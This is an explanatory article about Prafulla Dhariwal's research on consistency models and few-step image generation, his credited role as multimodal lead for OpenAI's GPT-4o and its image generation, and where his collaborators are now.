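In *Consistency Models* (2023), Song, Dhariwal and colleagues started from a version of diffusion that adds no fresh noise while generating an image, so each starting pattern of noise follows a fixed path to one image. An ordinary diffusion model moves along this path in small steps, while a consistency model learns to jump from any point on the path straight to its end.

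Training adjusts the network so that two neighbouring points on a path give the same answer. At the clean end of the path, the design forces the network to return its input unchanged. Otherwise, the network could make all its answers match by always returning a blank image. This rule also lets the correct answer spread back along the path during training, from nearly clean images to pure noise. Users can still improve the result by adding some noise to it and running the network again, though this takes longer.

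The neighbouring points can come from an existing diffusion model, in which case the training is called distillation. A model trained this way had a one-step FID of 3.55 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 6.20 on ImageNet at 64 pixels square, both records for distilled models. The points can also come from adding the same noise to a real image at two slightly different strengths, which requires no diffusion model. Models trained that way scored much worse, at 8.70 and 13.0. Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 model had reached 2.07 on the same ImageNet task, but with 250 steps.

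Dhariwal was second of the four authors, before Chen and Sutskever, and the paper lists no equal contributors. Song and Dhariwal wrote the follow-up, *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models* (2023), by themselves. They set out to make the second kind of training work as well as distillation.

They found a mistake in the earlier theory. To keep training stable, the earlier method took the answer for the cleaner point from a running average of the network's past versions. Using a toy example with only one possible image, they proved that this training signal stops depending on the image as the points get closer together, so they used the current version of the network instead.

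They also replaced LPIPS, a neural network that had measured the similarity between the two answers, with a simple formula based on pixel differences. Both LPIPS and the Inception network used to calculate FID had been trained on ImageNet, so some of the earlier scores may have been better than the image quality justified. With these and other changes, and a network twice as deep, one-step FID fell to 2.51 on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on ImageNet, better than distillation had achieved. At the original depth, the scores were 2.83 and 4.02.

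### Few-step generation since then

Later researchers have extended this work and found other ways to reach the same goal. *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024) developed a version in which the gap between neighbouring points shrinks to zero. In *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025), the network learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path, so it can cover the whole path in a single calculation. *AlphaFlow* (2025) describes this method as also being a form of continuous consistency.

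By 2026, one-step models had better FID scores than well-known models that take hundreds of steps. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, *CrossFlow* (2026) reports 1.62 in one step, against 2.27 and 2.06 for two widely used models with 250 steps. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reached 1.29, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 in a few steps. Dhariwal and Nichol's best score in 2021 at that size was 3.94, with 250 steps at low resolution and 250 more to enlarge the image.

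FID has become less reliable at this level. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found clear distortions in images from one-step models with low FID, including MeanFlow. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) therefore judges images with 14 networks instead of Inception alone. Its one-step model scored better on that measure than every released model in the comparison, although another model did better on Inception's features alone.

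## What was his part in GPT-4o, and what is his role now?

Since 2023, Dhariwal's name has appeared mainly in OpenAI's product credits rather than on research papers. OpenAI lists him as "multimodal lead" for GPT-4o, which it released on 13 May 2024. He led the work on sound and images, while others led the work on language, computing systems and safety. OpenAI still gave him the title of multimodal lead in December 2025.

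### What was new in GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a single multimodal model, and the "o" stands for "omni". According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it accepts any mixture of text, sound, images and video, and can produce text, sound and images.

Before then, people could talk to ChatGPT through Voice Mode, which used a chain of three models. The first turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Users waited 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 at its fastest, which is about as quick as a person in conversation.

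The chain also lost information, because only text passed from one model to the next. GPT-4 could not detect an upset tone, a second speaker or a dog barking in the background, and its replies could not include laughter or singing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained one neural network "end-to-end" on text, images and sound, so the network that produces the answer receives the sound directly.

GPT-4o matched the previous model, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, but was better in other languages and at understanding images and sound. It also cost developers half as much. A new tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, made many languages cheaper to process. A sample greeting in Marathi, the main language of Pune, took 33 pieces instead of 96.

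OpenAI released these abilities in stages. At launch, the public could give GPT-4o text and images but got only text back. The new voice mode followed, at first for a small group of users. Image generation came ten months after launch, although the original announcement had included sample pictures.

Safety testing was one reason for the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, describes tests by more than 100 outside experts who together spoke 45 languages. During testing, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. The old chain could not have done this, since its last model received only text. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use a few preset voices, recorded with actors, and added a separate program that cuts off the reply if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the program caught every meaningful change of voice, and about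 one in 25 of its alarms in English was false.

### Two posts and the headlines

In a post on X on 15 May 2024, Dhariwal called GPT-4o the first model from "the omni team". He described the launch as "a huge org-wide effort" and thanked some of his colleagues. Indian Startup News' *GPT-4o wouldn't have happened without you* reproduces the post.

Altman responded the same day. He wrote that GPT-4o would not have happened without Dhariwal's "vision, talent, conviction, and determination" over a long period. He added that this, "along with the work of many others", had led to what he hoped would be a revolution in how people use computers.

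Altman's post is the strongest public statement of Dhariwal's importance to GPT-4o. The words "vision" and "conviction" suggest that Dhariwal argued for a single model before it was an obvious choice, though Altman gave no details. The post is weaker evidence than a description of Dhariwal's work would be, because it was a chief executive's public praise for an employee in the week of a product launch.

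Much of the press coverage left out the many others. The headline in Indian Startup News turned Altman's sentence into a remark addressed to Dhariwal alone. Singh reported that Dhariwal "has been credited as the brain behind" GPT-4o, and Odisha TV called him "the mastermind". Neither Altman nor Dhariwal used either term in his post. Fortune India was more careful, writing that Dhariwal "reportedly steered" the project.

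### How OpenAI credited GPT-4o

The system card ends with several pages of credits, which are more detailed than the posts. They divide the work into large areas, each with its own leads, and list no overall leader for GPT-4o.

Dhariwal is the only person with the title "Multimodal lead". In the same part of the credits, OpenAI lists leads for narrower jobs. Alexis Conneau and James Betker, for example, led the initial training on audio, and Alexander Kirillov led the later training that shaped how the model behaves with sound and images. OpenAI also lists leads for encoders, which typically convert images or sound into a form that the main network can process, and for decoders, which do the reverse. Three people led the work on letting users interrupt the model while it was talking.

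The language side had separate leads. Aidan Clark, Alex Paino and Jacob Menick led the initial training, while Schulman and Barret Zoph headed the organisation responsible for the later training. Johannes Heidecke led safety. Dhariwal does not appear in any of these groups. His only other credit is on the launch announcement, where he is one of many authors.

The credits also name Mark Chen, his co-author on DALL·E 2 and consistency models, as "Multimodal organization lead". OpenAI does not explain how this differed from Dhariwal's title. Most likely, Chen managed the department and Dhariwal led the technical project within it.

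### Image generation inside GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's image generation in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) lists Dhariwal as one of the project's leaders, with "Multimodal Organization" beside his name, and as one of six people under "Foundational Research". Gabriel Goh, also one of the six, led the image generation work itself.

The first credit suggests a promotion, because "Multimodal organization" was part of Chen's title the year before and Chen appears in the 2025 credits only under "Special Thanks". The second credit is better evidence that Dhariwal was still doing research as well as managing, though the announcement does not define "foundational".

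The new system was much better than DALL·E 2 at spelling words inside pictures. According to OpenAI, it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one image, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Users could ask for changes in ordinary conversation, and the model could use earlier messages and pictures as context. It was slow, often taking up to a minute per image.

OpenAI has not published a full technical description, but one of the announcement's sample pictures contains a sketch of a possible design. It shows a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. The words on the board come from the prompt, which OpenAI's *Pagpapakilala ng 4o Image Generation* (2025), the Filipino edition of the announcement, prints in English. They begin by supposing that one large autoregressive transformer models text, pixels and sound together. Such a model predicts each piece from those before it, so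 the probability of a whole sequence is a product:

p(text, pixels, sound) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each x is a piece of text, picture or sound. One advantage listed on the board is "vast world knowledge". A model that has learned from text what a Marathi street sign says can use that knowledge when it draws one. Another advantage is that developers can shape the model's behaviour with words and pictures in the same way. The AI newsletter Interconnects called this greater control the most important change from DALL·E.

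The board also lists two drawbacks. First, different kinds of data contain very different amounts of detail. A short caption might be 20 or 30 pieces of text, while a picture 1,024 pixels square has more than three million colour values. Second, the computation is "not adaptive". A plain transformer does about the same amount of computation for every piece of data, so it would do as much for a patch of empty sky as for a letter in a sign.

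The proposed fixes are to model a compressed version of the data and to add a powerful decoder. A small diagram at the bottom shows the order:

tokens → transformer → diffusion → pixels

In this design, the transformer would process the request as tokens, the small pieces it works with, and generate a compressed description that sets out the picture's layout. A diffusion model would then turn that description into pixels and fill in the fine detail.

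Dhariwal had already worked on compression in Jukebox and a diffusion decoder in DALL·E 2. A sequence of tokens could keep more detail, such as the order of letters in a word, than DALL·E 2's single CLIP embedding.

The sketch is weak evidence of how GPT-4o works. It is a prompt written to show off the model's handwriting, it starts with "suppose", and OpenAI chose the picture as the best of eight attempts. The system card calls GPT-4o an "autoregressive omni model", which supports the first half of the sketch, but it does not mention a diffusion decoder.

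### What became of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model for a little over a year. OpenAI announced its successor in *Introducing GPT‑5* on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users objected to losing it so suddenly, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT-4o*. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

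### His role since then

OpenAI replaced the image generator on 16 December 2025 with a new version of ChatGPT Images, which was up to four times faster and was better at changing one part of a photograph without altering the rest. *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of the announcement, lists Dhariwal as "Multimodal Lead", one of six project leaders. Goh was research lead, and Aditya Ramesh, another main DALL·E 2 author, was "World Simulation Lead".

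The same credits list Dhariwal among 14 people under "Exec", alongside Altman and Chen. This puts him among the senior people who oversaw the release, but does not give him an executive job title. Unlike in March, he is not listed in any of the groups of researchers.

This is the latest dated first-hand evidence of his position. LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, still listed him at OpenAI in an entry last reviewed on 12 March 2026, but its only source is his personal website, so it adds little. The website is undated and still describes him as a research scientist, in a description that doesn't mention GPT-4o.

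His part of the company may have changed in 2026. In February, TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, said that the teams behind DALL·E and the video generator Sora were short of resources, and that OpenAI had closed several projects outside language models in a reorganisation. Chen told the Financial Times that the company was still committed to long-term basic research. Image generation continued, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) announced another version on 21 April. Dhariwal may still be multimodal lead, but the evidence for that title dates from December 2025 and is now a year old.

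Dhariwal has made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or timelines. Even *Lessons from Prafulla Dhariwal*, an online collection of his supposed advice, draws only on co-written papers and one post.

### Where his main collaborators are now

Several of the people who wrote papers with Dhariwal also worked on GPT-4o or its image generator. The table shows their main credits.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | 4o image generation (March 2025) | ChatGPT Images (December 2025) |
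|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Chen | Multimodal organization lead | Special thanks | Chief Research Officer |
| Alex Nichol | Joint lead, visual generation and data infrastructure | Core research | Research collaborator |
| Heewoo Jun | Joint lead, visual generation and encoders | Core research | Not listed |
| Yang Song | Not listed | Research contributor | Not listed |
| Alec Radford | Core contributor | Not listed | Not listed |
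| Ilya Sutskever | Additional leadership | Not listed | Not listed |

Chen was still OpenAI's Chief Research Officer in February 2026, when TechBriefly quoted him. Nichol's credit suggests that he was still at OpenAI in December 2025.

On 14 May 2024, the day after GPT-4o's launch, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He then co-founded a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, and became its chief executive in 2025. Radford left at the end of 2024 to do independent research. Press reports from September 2025 said that Song had moved to Meta. Jun's last credit here is from March 2025, but he may be missing from the December list simply because he was working on something else.
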